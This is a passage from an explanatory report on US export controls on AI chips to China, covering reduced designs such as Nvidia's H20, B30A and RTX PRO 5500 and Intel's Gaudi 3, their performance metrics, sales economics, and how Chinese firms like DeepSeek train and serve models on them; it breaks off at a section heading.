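Intel made the same switch from limiting links to limiting computing power. In 2023 it launched a Chinese version of its Gaudi 2 accelerator with slower links between cards, which was the right cut for the 2022 test (Tom's Hardware, *Intel Launches Cut-Down AI Accelerator Gaudi 2 for Chinese Market*). After the October 2023 rule, it prepared two Chinese versions of the next generation, Gaudi 3. The HL-328 module was due in June 2024 and the HL-388 card that September. *Intel's Gaudi 3 is coming to China*, also from Tom's Hardware,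 reported that both kept the full 128 gigabytes of memory but had a power limit of only 450 watts.

TechNode (2024) estimated that Intel would have to remove about 92% of Gaudi 3's performance, citing the 4,800 limit on TPP. Gaudi 3 reaches 1,835 teraflops at 16 bits, a TPP of 29,360, so a cut of 84% would be enough to get below 4,800. A 92% cut fits the 2,400 threshold for the notice requirement better. It would bring Gaudi 3's TPP to about 2,350, within 20 points of the H20's, even though the two companies' chips were quite different. In 2025 Intel's Gaudi chips came under a licence requirement as well, according to Wccftech's *Intel Sees No Leverage From the Trump Administration*.

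### The B30A

Nvidia had been planning a version of Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, for China since at least July 2024, when Lim relayed a Reuters report that it was working on one with the Chinese distributor Inspur. By August 2025 the proposed chip was called the B30A. Kurtenbach (2025) reported in *'It's up to, of course, the United States government'* that Huang confirmed he was offering China a successor to the H20 but said the decision belonged to the US government.

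Nvidia planned the B30A as half of a B300, its best Blackwell chip. It would have one compute die instead of two and four stacks of high-bandwidth memory instead of eight, for 144 gigabytes of memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia had cut down the A800, H800 and H20 to fit a published threshold, but the B30A would still be far above any such threshold.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia could be readying B30A accelerator for Chinese market* lists the B300 at 15 petaflops, or 15,000 teraflops, at 4-bit precision.

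TPP of the B300 = 15,000 × 4 = 60,000

TPP of the B30A = 60,000 ÷ 2 = 30,000

The same list gives 5 petaflops for the B300 at 16 bits, which would mean a TPP of 80,000, but that rate appears to apply only when the chip skips zeros. The dense rate would be half as high and the TPP 40,000, so the 4-bit result determines the chip's TPP.

A TPP of 30,000 would put the B30A at more than six times the 4,800 limit, nearly 13 times the H20's TPP and almost twice the H200's. Even on the largest printable die, 858 square millimetres, its performance density would be 35, against a limit of 5.92. Its memory bandwidth equals the H20's, so the April 2025 letter would have covered it even if 3A090 had not. Exporting the chip to China would therefore have required a licence, although Tom's Hardware, following Reuters, wrote that it would meet US export controls.

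For a few weeks a licence seemed possible. Trump suggested in August 2025 that he was open to a version of Blackwell for China, and Huang told analysts that it was "a real possibility". Members of Congress from both parties objected even to weaker chips. The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that the administration never agreed to Nvidia's request for Blackwell. The administration instead approved the H200, which has about half of the B30A's computing power but about 20% more memory bandwidth. The January 2026 rule did not change the B30A's status, because the chip exceeds the TPP limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review.

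### When a special design pays

A chip maker considering another design for China has to guess how long the export rules will allow it to be sold there. In the following example, every input except the price is an assumption.

Gain = (margin per chip × chips per month × months on sale) − design cost − stock lost

Suppose a maker sells a reduced chip for $12,000, about the average price implied by the H20 forecast for 2024, and each one costs $6,000 to make. It sells 10,000 a month, so its margin is $60 million a month. The design costs $100 million, a low figure that assumes the maker switches off parts of an existing chip instead of designing a new one. When the rule changes, the maker is left with six months' supply, made up of chips it cannot sell and firm orders it cannot cancel. At $6,000 each, those 60,000 chips cost it $360 million.

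Months needed to break even = (100 + 360) ÷ 60 ≈ 7.7

With these numbers, a chip would earn $200 million if it lasted as long as the A800 and $380 million if it lasted as long as the H20. It would lose $40 million if it lasted only seven months, as the H800 did.

The time needed to break even depends much more on stock than on design cost. Doubling the design cost would add less than two months. Holding twelve months of stock and orders instead of six would raise the total to almost fourteen months on sale, about as long as the H20 had. Twelve months is a realistic worst case, because Nvidia's annual report mentions past lead times of more than a year for some supplies. Six months may be slightly high, because at the same assumed 50% margin, Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge equals between four and five months of H20 production at the rate of early 2025.

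The maker can improve its odds by recovering some of its money. AMD eventually reversed about 45% of its MI308 charge, and a similar recovery in the example would shorten the break-even period to five months. The maker can also sell the chip elsewhere, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H800, or delay the step that turns a general die into a Chinese product. A thin margin lengthens the break-even period. At 18%, the margin implied by AMD's licensed sales, it would be 32 months, and no Nvidia design that Washington later blocked has lasted half that long.

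By this measure the H20 probably made money. SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2024 and Nvidia's reported sales for early 2025 add up to about $17 billion, and half of that would cover the charge with almost $4 billion to spare. But the formula ignores the opportunity cost of factory capacity. The H20 uses as much silicon as an H100 and needs the same advanced packaging to attach its memory, and both were scarce. If a maker can sell every full-strength chip it produces, the gain from making a reduced chip is its profit minus the profit on the full-strength chip it displaced, which can easily be negative. The exception is a reduced chip built from dies too faulty to sell at full strength, which a design with most of its arithmetic units switched off could in principle use.

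## Graphics cards used in place of data-centre chips

Nvidia can still send Chinese companies a fairly powerful chip without a US licence by selling it as a professional graphics card. Engineers, architects and film studios use these cards in workstations (high-end desktop computers). The cards have the same kind of processor as gaming cards but much more memory, of the cheaper GDDR type. Nvidia has adapted two of them to meet the US limits, the RTX 6000D in 2025 and the RTX PRO 5500 in 2026. Chinese internet companies considered both for running AI models in data centres. They mostly decided against the first but have ordered millions of the second, although the two are nearly the same product.

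### How much fits under the limits

Both cards use Nvidia's 750-square-millimetre GB202 die. If Nvidia sold this die as a data-centre chip, it would have to notify BIS once the TPP reached 2,400. Workstation cards are exempt from the density limits, so Nvidia can sell one with the same die and almost twice that TPP, just under 4,800, without notifying BIS.

The memory bandwidth limit that the US government reportedly set by letter in April 2025, about 1,400 gigabytes per second, seems to cover graphics cards too, since Nvidia has kept both cards just below it. Nvidia lists the full-strength card in the range, the RTX PRO 6000, at 1,792 gigabytes per second. A card's memory bandwidth depends on how many data lines connect the processor to its memory and how fast each line runs.

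Memory bandwidth = data lines × gigabits per second per line ÷ 8

RTX PRO 6000: 512 × 28 ÷ 8 = 1,792 gigabytes per second

RTX 6000D: 448 × 25 ÷ 8 = 1,400 gigabytes per second

Nvidia removed an eighth of the card's memory data lines and slowed the rest by about a tenth. Either change alone would have left the card above the export limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second, at 1,568 or 1,600. The RTX PRO 5500 has the same memory arrangement, and its official bandwidth is 1,398 gigabytes per second. Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090* suggested that Nvidia slowed the memory to save power or protect sales of its more expensive cards. The export limit is a better explanation, because 1,398 is only 2 gigabytes per second below it.

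Neither card has Nvidia's dedicated links to other chips, which the company has left out of its gaming dies since the previous generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly developing new AI chip for China that meets export controls*. Cards in a server instead exchange data over the ordinary PCIe connection and through network adapters, as they do in Nvidia's own servers with up to eight RTX PRO 6000s. This arrangement is cheap and keeps the cards far below any interconnect limit, but it makes them poorly suited to training.

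| | RTX 6000D | RTX PRO 5500 | H20, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 84 GB GDDR7 | 84 GB GDDR7 | 96 GB HBM |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,398 GB/s | 1,398 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
| TPP | At least 3,105 | Not published | 2,368 |
| Dedicated links | None | None | 900 GB/s |
| Price in China | About $7,000 | About $11,400 | $10,000 to $12,000 |
| Position in late 2026 | Out of production | Deliveries due in early 2027 | Needs a licence; Nvidia has stopped shipping it |

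### Weak demand for the RTX 6000D

Nvidia designed the RTX 6000D partly to fill the gap that the H20 left in April 2025. Tom's Hardware lists it at 97.04 teraflops at 32 bits, so its total processing performance (TPP) is at least about 3,105.

TPP ≥ 97.04 × 32 ≈ 3,105

The card's TPP may be higher in a shorter number format, but even this minimum is 31% above the H20's. Divided by the 750-square-millimetre die area, it gives a performance density of at least 4.1, so Nvidia would have had to notify BIS before shipping the card as a data-centre chip.

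But Chinese customers had bought the H20 for its memory, and the new card had about a third of the H20's memory bandwidth. Shipments began in September 2025 at about 50,000 yuan ($7,000) a card. Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies that preferred not to order, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia's Latest AI Chip For China Finds Few Takers*, which relays a Reuters report based on people familiar with the purchasing talks. Bank analysts had expected far more interest, with JPMorgan forecasting production of 1.5 million cards in the second half of 2025 and Morgan Stanley putting the pipeline at 2 million.

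The RTX 5090, Nvidia's best gaming card, outperformed the RTX 6000D. The US bars the 5090 from China, but grey-market dealers there sold it for less than half the price of the 6000D. This made it an alternative for companies that cared more about speed than about memory capacity or official supply.

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance also had reason to wait for better chips. Washington had just agreed to license the H20 again, and the companies were waiting for their orders to go through. They hoped for the B30A as well, which they expected to perform up to six times better than the H20 at twice the price.

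The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases* cites a Financial Times report from the same month that Chinese regulators had told leading technology companies to cancel their RTX 6000D orders. If so, some companies had ordered the card, and political pressure partly explains its weak sales.

### The RTX PRO 5500

Nvidia added the RTX PRO 5500 to its website in September 2026. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*, could find no press release for it. The product page listed 84 gigabytes of GDDR7 memory, a bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second, a maximum power of 600 watts, a PCIe 5.0 connection and 21,760 processor cores, but no price. Tom's Hardware had to leave the clock speed and teraflops blank when it compared the card with others in the range.

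Without those two figures, nobody outside Nvidia can calculate the card's TPP. The core count is not enough, because Nvidia can lower the rate at which the cores run without removing any. The RTX 5090 has the same number of cores and may not be exported to China, so an RTX PRO 5500 that ran every core at the same rate would also exceed the limit. Nvidia lowered the rate for the RTX 5090 D, a gaming card for China that kept the full core count but had about 30% less AI throughput. A Reuters report carried by The Indian Express in October 2026 describes the RTX PRO 5500 as compliant with the export rules and says the specifications Reuters saw put its performance close to the RTX 6000D's. If that is right, its TPP is below 4,800, but the evidence for this is news reports and Nvidia's willingness to sell the card.

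The RTX PRO 5500 can hold a model with 70 gigabytes of weights in memory and read all the weights about 20 times a second. An H20 can read them 57 times a second. A US reseller lists the RTX PRO 5500 at $17,999, according to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*. The Chinese bulk price is about $11,400, more than a third lower, and Chinese companies paid roughly the same for an H20.

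Nvidia sells the card as a "Workstation Edition", and the exemption from the density limits depends on that description, but the card is less clearly a desktop product than the name suggests. Digital Trends' *Nvidia's new 84GB GPU can split itself in two for AI-heavy workplaces* describes a card for rack-mounted machines that a company runs centrally, with optional liquid cooling. The owner can divide it into two isolated 42-gigabyte halves so that two users can share it, and Nvidia recommends this on its page for "rack-mounted deployments".

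Nvidia was developing a server rack for 256 of these cards but has put it on hold until the US and Chinese governments give more guidance, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips*, citing the technology news site The Information. It is hard to see how a company could market a 256-card rack as anything but data-centre equipment. If BIS decided that Nvidia was marketing the card itself for data centres, a TPP of 2,400 or more would put it in 3A090.b at least, without any change to the rules.

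### The orders

All the large order figures come from unnamed sources. In October 2026, people familiar with the matter told Reuters that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million cards at about $11,400 each, worth over $35 billion, and that orders from China as a whole had passed 6 million. One source said Nvidia had told its partners to expect 5% to 10% of the cards they had requested. Another said Nvidia could make at most 3 million cards for the whole world in 2027. The three Chinese companies did not respond to Reuters, and Nvidia's spokesperson commented on the growth of Chinese rivals but not on the orders.

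Later reports raised the order total. In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* cited a Bloomberg report of orders worth $70 billion, or about 6.4 million cards at $11,000 each. In early December, The Information reported orders for more than 10 million cards and said Nvidia planned to make about 6 million over one to two years. *大陸CSP瘋搶輝達RTX PRO 5500 麗臺、微星、技嘉等受惠*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, attributes the production figure to two Nvidia employees.

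The delivery figures are hard to reconcile. Five to ten per cent of 6 million orders is 300,000 to 600,000 cards, far fewer than the 3 million that Nvidia might make in 2027. Either most of the cards will go to customers outside China or the percentage covers only an early period. Bloomberg's figure supports the second explanation, since its sources expected deliveries of "some tens of thousands", about 1% of the orders, over the next few months. Reuters' sources expected samples in December 2026 and commercial deliveries in the first quarter of 2027.

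The order totals probably overstate what Chinese companies would buy. A customer that expects to receive a tenth of its order has reason to order more than it needs, and may place the same request with several distributors. Ten million cards would cost about $110 billion, nine times SemiAnalysis's forecast for H20 sales in all of 2024, and would draw 6 gigawatts at full power, not counting cooling. The best evidence on record is for a much smaller order. Tansun Technology, a listed company in Shenzhen that provides AI computing services, disclosed on 13 October that it had agreed to buy 20,000 of the cards. It warned investors that shortages and foreign export controls could delay or reduce the delivery.

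### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The card changed very little from the RTX 6000D. Nvidia enabled 170 of the die's 192 processing blocks, up from 156, left the memory unchanged, and charged about 60% more. The difference in demand must come mostly from which other chips Chinese companies could get.

Two of Reuters' sources gave the same explanation for the shift. In 2025 buyers thought the RTX 6000D was too expensive for what it did and expected Washington to allow stronger chips. A year later the administration still had not allowed Blackwell data-centre chips, the H200 came with licensing conditions, and computing power remained scarce. Nvidia has stopped making the RTX 6000D, and one source said its market price in China had doubled.

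The grey-market RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost less than half as much as the RTX 6000D in 2025, is no longer a cheap alternative either. TechRadar reports a worldwide shortage of the card, and a German hardware specialist said in October that one of Nvidia's partners could no longer order the parts to build it.

The end of Hopper shipments and the new limits on renting abroad both came in November, too late to explain the October orders. But they came before The Information's higher total and probably explain some of the increase.

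Most buyers want the cards for inference, according to Reuters' sources. The Information reported that ByteDance and others had also linked large numbers of them in early tests and found that they could pretrain small models. Pretraining is the first and most computing-intensive stage of building a model. Companies have asked server makers to help them get more out of the cards, whose main weakness is memory. A company with better chips would probably not pretrain models on these cards, because they lack dedicated links to one another and the electricity is expensive.

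### Competition for TSMC's capacity

Nvidia's supply of chips that comply with the rules depends partly on how it divides its manufacturing capacity among its products. Two of Reuters' sources said that from 2027 Nvidia would give much of its capacity at TSMC to Rubin, its next platform for large data centres, ahead of products such as the RTX PRO 5500.

Three million cards need at least 43,000 standard 300-millimetre wafers, and ten million need 143,000, because each wafer has room for about 70 whole dies of 750 square millimetres. Nvidia can use many imperfect dies, since the card needs only 170 working blocks out of 192, but other losses would raise the number of wafers needed. Each card also carries 28 memory chips, so three million cards need 84 million of them at a time when memory is expensive.

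A graphics card is in one way easier to supply than an H20, because it needs no high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging and so leaves both for Nvidia's data-centre chips. Rubin's processors also use a newer manufacturing process than the GB202 die, so the two do not compete for exactly the same production lines. Reuters' sources did not explain what causes the conflict. One possible cause is that TSMC is converting older lines to the newer process.

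The card does bring in more per die than Nvidia's gaming products. TechRadar calculated that the same configuration of the die brings in 5.7 times as much in a Chinese bulk order as it did in the RTX 5090 at that card's launch price of $1,999. The extra memory accounts for only part of the difference. Jeff Fisher, a senior vice-president at Nvidia, said in October that the company had not discontinued the RTX 5090, but admitted that supply was tight. He did not say how Nvidia divides the dies between the two cards.

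The supply of RTX PRO 5500 cards to Chinese buyers depends on how profitable the card is for Nvidia compared with Rubin, which Nvidia cannot sell them. If the reported numbers are roughly right, limited production will restrict Chinese purchases in 2027 more than the export limits do. The shortage would also weaken the argument that a permitted product keeps Chinese companies on Nvidia's hardware, since a company that receives a tenth of its order has to fill the rest of its data centre with other chips.

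### Whether Washington will restrict the cards

Neither BIS nor Congress had restricted these workstation cards by early December 2026. The BIS rule of 16 November covers remote access and exports to five countries with a higher risk of diversion, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). It does not restrict direct sales of the cards to China.

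Congress is considering several bills on chips and China, and some lawmakers want to attach them to the annual defence bill. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes four of them and mentions no limit on workstation cards. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the export rules, which would mainly make the rules harder to loosen. The others deal with tracking chips, chipmaking equipment and rented computing power. But House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that there was growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). At the end of the month Nvidia signalled that it was open to supporting limits on advanced chips. Jensen Huang, whom the board had reinstated as chief executive on 23 November,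 was due to answer questions from three congressional committees in the first week of December.

BIS could lower the bandwidth limit without Congress by sending Nvidia another letter, but choosing the new limit would be difficult. Nvidia lists the next card down, the RTX PRO 5000, at 1,344 gigabytes per second, only 4% less than the RTX PRO 5500, so a limit that stopped the 5500 but allowed the 5000 would achieve little. A much lower limit would cover more of the cards that designers and gamers buy, and Nvidia already complains that the controls cover gaming products nearly five years old.

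Nvidia has less to lose from such a letter than it did in April 2025. It made the H20 and the RTX 6000D for China, but it also offers the RTX PRO 5500 in the United States, at a higher price. It could sell leftover cards there or use the remaining dies for the RTX 5090, although customers outside China might not buy millions of 84-gigabyte cards quickly.

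## What a reduced chip can do in a data centre

The value of a reduced chip to a Chinese buyer depends on the job. The features a chip maker cuts determine how well the chip can process long prompts, generate answers or train models.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It first reads the prompt, a stage called prefill, and then writes the answer, a stage called decoding. Computing power is the main limit on prefill, and memory bandwidth is the main limit on decoding.

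Operators can ease the memory bandwidth limit by serving many users on each pass through the weights. But for each new token, the chip also has to read the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in that conversation. Users can't share these caches. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), memory bandwidth therefore limits this part of the work however many users the chip serves.

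A chip's peak arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth is the number of operations it can do in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Liu (2026) calculates in *Think Before You Grid-Search* that at 8-bit precision this is about 590 for the H100 and 74 for the H20. Decoding for 64 users of a model like DeepSeek's needs only about 11 operations per byte. When this job takes up 80% of the memory bandwidth, an H20 uses 12% of its computing power and an H100 about 1.5%. Most of the computing power that Nvidia removed to make the H20 would therefore have been idle on this job.

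Decoding also depends partly on computing power, and prefill partly on memory bandwidth. *SPAD* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations of H100s running a model with 176 billion weights. Halving the computing power made decoding 22% slower, and cutting the memory bandwidth by 40% made prefill 17% slower. The H20 has far less than half of the H100's computing power, so the cut should slow its decoding by somewhat more than 22% when it serves many users.

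### A worked example

For a single user, memory sets a ceiling on the speed of the answer:

Tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

To run a model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, the chip reads all 70 gigabytes of weights for every token of the answer, plus the cache, which is small for one user. For every token of the prompt, it does about two operations per weight, or 140 billion operations, so a prompt of 8,000 tokens takes about 1,120 trillion operations.

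| | H100 | H200 | H20 | GDDR workstation card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 4,800 | 4,000 | 1,398 |
| Teraflops at 8 bits | 1,979 | 1,979 | 296 | Under 600 |
| Most tokens per second, one user | 48 | 69 | 57 | 20 |
| Least time to read an 8,000-token prompt | 0.6 s | 0.6 s | 3.8 s | 1.9 s |
| 8,000-token conversations that fit in memory | 3 | 27 | 9 | 5 |

The last column combines the memory of an RTX PRO 5500 with the highest arithmetic speed that the TPP limit of 4,800 allows.

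The H20 generates each token of the answer 3.4 milliseconds faster than the H100 but takes 0.4 milliseconds longer to process each token of the prompt. It therefore finishes first unless the prompt is more than about eight times as long as the answer. A chatbot that gives long replies to short questions runs faster on the H20, while a program that summarises long reports runs faster on the H100. The H200 is faster than the H20 at both processing the prompt and generating the answer, but its lead in generating the answer is only 20%.

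Memory capacity also limits how many users a chip can serve at once. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives the cache of a model of about this size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, as 328 kilobytes per token, so an 8,000-token conversation needs 2.6 gigabytes. The weights leave 10 gigabytes free on an H100 and 26 on an H20. With its memory full, an H20 could serve nine users at a total of about 385 tokens a second, and an H100 could serve three at a total of about 130. The gap is much smaller when an operator spreads the model over eight chips, because the weights then take up less of each chip's memory.

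Real systems fall short of these ceilings. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) assumes that a chip can sustain 75% of its rated memory bandwidth, which would bring the H20 down to 43 tokens a second. Liu measured 81% on a cluster of H20s. In tests of a small model with one user at a time, *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found that the H100 used a smaller share of its bandwidth than cheaper cards did. The server's main processor takes a fixed time to launch each step, and that delay is a larger share of a shorter step. On small models, faster memory therefore helps less than the ratio of bandwidths suggests.

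### Giving each phase its own chips

An operator can avoid the H20's weakness by running prefill on one group of chips and decoding on another, as DeepSeek does in production. The first group then sends each conversation's cache to the second. For the 8,000-token prompt above, the transfer takes about 0.05 seconds over a 50-gigabyte-per-second network adapter.

Splitting the phases also makes better use of GDDR cards. In the example, the workstation card could process the prompt up to twice as fast as the H20, but it generates the answer at about a third of the speed. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) argues that GDDR chips in general suit prefill but have too little bandwidth to decode on their own. HBM costs about three times as much per gigabyte, so using it for prefill wastes money. The paper's system, which combines both kinds of memory, delivered up to 3.2 times the useful output of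 systems with only one.

A Chinese company that still has H20s could use RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards to read prompts and keep the H20s for writing answers. A company that has only workstation cards has to write answers on them too, or use a smaller model.

### Models too big for one chip

DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights, far more than one chip can hold. It is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 blocks of weights, called experts, and the model sends each token to only 8 of them, so it uses about 37 billion weights per token. Different tokens need different experts, though, so with 64 users at once the chips have to fetch about 87% of the experts in each layer, by Liu's calculation. The design therefore reduces arithmetic much more than memory traffic, which suits a chip like the H20.

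Liu examined a later DeepSeek model of the same size on 16 H20s. If the chips split every calculation between them, each has to store the whole cache, and the cluster can hold about 70 conversations. If each chip handles its own users' caches, the cluster can hold about 644, but a user working alone gets answers 2.4 times more slowly. These are calculated limits, but the setup is realistic because China's Ant Group has served a DeepSeek model on 16 H20s.

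Spreading a model over several servers also makes its speed depend on the links between them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calculates that communication alone would limit that model to 67 tokens per second per user over ordinary 400-gigabit network adapters. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, where fast dedicated links join all the chips, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200. The H20's fast dedicated links reach only the other chips in its own server.

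A link's performance also depends on its latency, the delay before a message arrives. In decoding, latency matters more than bandwidth because the chips exchange small messages very often (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). A limit on gigabytes per second, like the one in the 2022 rule, doesn't restrict latency.

The best chip can depend on the model's design. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), from the Chinese AI company StepFun, compared the theoretical cost of decoding on the H800, H20, A800 and Huawei's Ascend 910B. The H20 was the cheapest for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and the H800 for DeepSeek-V3. The difference comes from attention, the step in which the model reads its cache. With 8,000 tokens of context, Qwen3's attention needs about 32 operations per byte of cache, and the H20 can do 74. DeepSeek's compressed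 cache saves memory but raises the requirement to about 510, which only the H800 of the four can meet. StepFun's own model needs about 128. Chinese developers can therefore partly choose which export limit affects them, but a model designed around one chip may run badly on the next one that Washington permits.

### The best chip within the rules

In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) identified which chip features the 2022 and 2023 rules restrict. They then searched the permitted designs, not just the ones Nvidia chose to build, for those that run language models fastest. Their optimised designs were 4% faster than a restricted chip at prefill and 27% faster at decoding.

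The gain in decoding is larger because the 2023 test ignored memory bandwidth. The search covered inference, so it doesn't show that a permitted chip could match a restricted one in training. The designs are also only on paper. Since the letters of April 2025, a chip maker would probably need a licence to sell the best decoding design.

Ning and Wentzlaff recommend adding limits on a chip's architecture to the existing measures. Combining TPP with architectural limits reduced the spread in speed among chips of equal rating running the same model by a factor of up to 42. They also recommend using architecture to distinguish data-centre chips from others. 3A090 currently bases that distinction on how the maker markets the chip. Regulators could then define a class of gaming chips that are good at graphics but inherently poor at AI.

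Such limits would be harder to administer than TPP, because an exporter or customs officer may not be able to check a chip's internal features. Shortly before the April 2025 letter, *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank IFP, proposed the simpler approach of making memory bandwidth a third published limit or restricting any data-centre chip that shares a package with export-controlled HBM.

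### How DeepSeek trained on the H800

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The chips' slow links mattered most for tensor parallelism, a method in which several chips share each matrix multiplication and constantly exchange partial results. DeepSeek avoided this method in training and instead gave different layers to different chips, arranging the work so that chips could calculate on one batch of data while sending results from another.

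The experts were harder to arrange, because each token has to travel to the chips that hold its eight experts. An H800 can send 200 gigabytes per second over its dedicated links inside a server, but only 50 through its network adapter to other servers. If a token's experts were on eight different servers, the chip would have to send the token over the slower network eight times. DeepSeek therefore divided the experts into eight groups, one per server, and designed the model to choose from at most four groups for each token. The chip sends one copy to each of those servers, where the faster internal links carry it to the chips that need it. This at least halves the worst-case traffic between servers, but gives the model somewhat less choice of experts.

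DeepSeek also reduced the computation needed for training. V3 needs about 250 billion operations per token, a tenth of what a conventional model with 405 billion weights needs. The company did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, when most developers still used 16, and reported that this reduced accuracy by less than 0.25% on two smaller models.

During training, these methods used up to 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each H800, or about 15%, for communication, although an H100 would also have needed some. DeepSeek's engineers also had to write much of the communication software themselves, which a company with less skilled staff might not manage.

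### Training on other reduced and Chinese chips

The H20 is a much worse training chip than the H800, because its full-speed links can't make up for its much lower computing power. Matching the peak computing power of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would take about 13,700 H20s. Even so, IFP inferred from Tencent's own reports that the company had probably used H20s to train its model Hunyuan-Large. IFP calculated that the training would have taken at least four months on a cluster under the US supercomputer threshold, which is equivalent to about 2,700 H20s.

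According to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), Nvidia's H200 had about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip at the end of 2025. IFP thought the gap in practice was wider, because Huawei's software was prone to malfunction and hard to fix, especially in large clusters. It reported that DeepSeek owned Nvidia H800s but, under pressure from the Chinese government, tried to train on Huawei's chips and failed to complete the run.

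One failed run is weak evidence, and IFP was arguing against selling the H200 to China. Huawei has trained its own Pangu models on Ascend chips, so training on them is possible, at least for the company that designs them. Software also improves with use, so a judgement from December 2025 may already be too harsh.

### Many weak chips in place of a few strong ones

In principle, a buyer can make up for weak chips by using more of them. To estimate the cost, IFP compared training clusters, with Nvidia's B300, the best Blackwell chip, as the standard. It assumed that servers make up 71% of the cost of a B300 cluster, networking 19% and energy 10%, and that each chip needs the same spending on networking, however fast it is. The table applies these shares to IFP's figures for the rental price, speed and power of eight-chip servers.

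| Chip | Number format | Servers needed to match one B300 server | Power of those servers | Cost of the cluster (B300 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 8-bit | 1 | 15 kW | 1 |
| H200 | 8-bit | 2.25 | 23 kW | 1.5 |
| A100 | 16-bit | 7.2 | 47 kW | 3.0 |
| V100 | 16-bit | 36 | 126 kW | 10 |

IFP's own estimate for the H200 is also about 50% extra. The V100, an old chip that needs no US licence for China, costs ten times as much, even though its servers rent for less than a tenth of the price of a B300 server. Networking accounts for more than two-thirds of the V100's total cost. The table slightly understates the A100 and V100, because a 16-bit operation is more precise than an 8-bit one. It may overstate the H200, because the B300 can also calculate at 4 bits. If developers learn to train fully in that format, IFP estimates that a dollar spent on an H200 cluster will buy only about a fifth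 as much training as a dollar spent on a B300 cluster.

*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that reaching the same training target would cost $8 million to $14 million with H100s and $19 million to $32 million with A100s. Training on A100s is therefore about 2.3 times as expensive, close to the ratio of about 2.1 that IFP's figures give for the A100 against the H200.

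IFP did not price an H20 cluster, but its method suggests why buyers would avoid one for training. Fifteen H20 servers do as much 8-bit arithmetic as one B300 server. If networking cost the same per chip, the network for an H20 cluster would cost almost three times as much as an entire B300 cluster that does the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic. This is an upper estimate, because slower chips produce less data to exchange and can use a cheaper network.

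More chips also mean more failures. In a large training run the chips work in step, so one failure usually stops all of them until the operator restarts from the last saved copy. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 2,048 chips would have a failure about every 21 hours, and a cluster of 13,700 would have one about every three hours. Engineers can save copies more often, but saving takes time. With more chips, they also have to divide the model into smaller pieces, so each chip spends more of its time exchanging results.

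These problems affect inference much less. Users' requests are largely independent, so an operator can send them to separate servers, and a failure affects only the users on that server. Total throughput then grows almost in proportion to the number of weak chips, provided that each group of chips is large enough to hold the model. IFP found the H200 and Blackwell nearly equal in value for many kinds of inference. The exception was large mixture-of-experts models at normal response speeds. Industry experts told IFP that the H200 would typically be 2.5 to 5 times worse value for these models, because its dedicated links join 8 chips, while Blackwell's can join 72.

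### What DeepSeek's success does not settle

DeepSeek trained V3, a strong model, on chips that the 2022 rule had left with their full computing power for AI. Some people took V3 as proof that export controls don't work. Its success is good evidence that the 2022 rule was badly designed, but much weaker evidence about the later limits, which did reduce computing power.

Beyond the final training run, a company also needs chips to test ideas, including those it abandons, and to serve the finished model to users. DeepSeek designed a network that could connect 16,384 GPUs but installed just over 2,000, because of what its engineers called "policy and regulatory constraints". Its chief executive has said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. Most of DeepSeek's methods also work on full-strength chips, so a US company with ten times as many chips can adopt them.

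If a Chinese company falls behind, that doesn't show that the controls held it back either. The cause may instead be its funding, its staff or Beijing's restrictions on buying foreign chips, and nobody can observe what DeepSeek, for example, would have built with 16,000 H100s.

The total supply of computing power depends on the job the chips are doing. In April 2025, Chinese companies were waiting for about 1.3 million H20s, according to IFP. Those chips equal about 194,000 H100s by TPP, but about 1.55 million by memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating answers. BIS measures quantities in aggregate TPP, so its caps correspond to the smaller figure.

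## Selling an older chip under licence

The H200 has 6.7 times the computing power of the H20 and 20% more memory bandwidth, so it is worth more to a Chinese data centre than any chip Nvidia could have designed to stay below the limits in 3A090. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved customers in China, and BIS issued a rule to that effect five weeks later. A chip maker that sells an older chip this way doesn't have to design one for China, but it must meet the rule's conditions and pay a 25% tariff.

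### The ceiling

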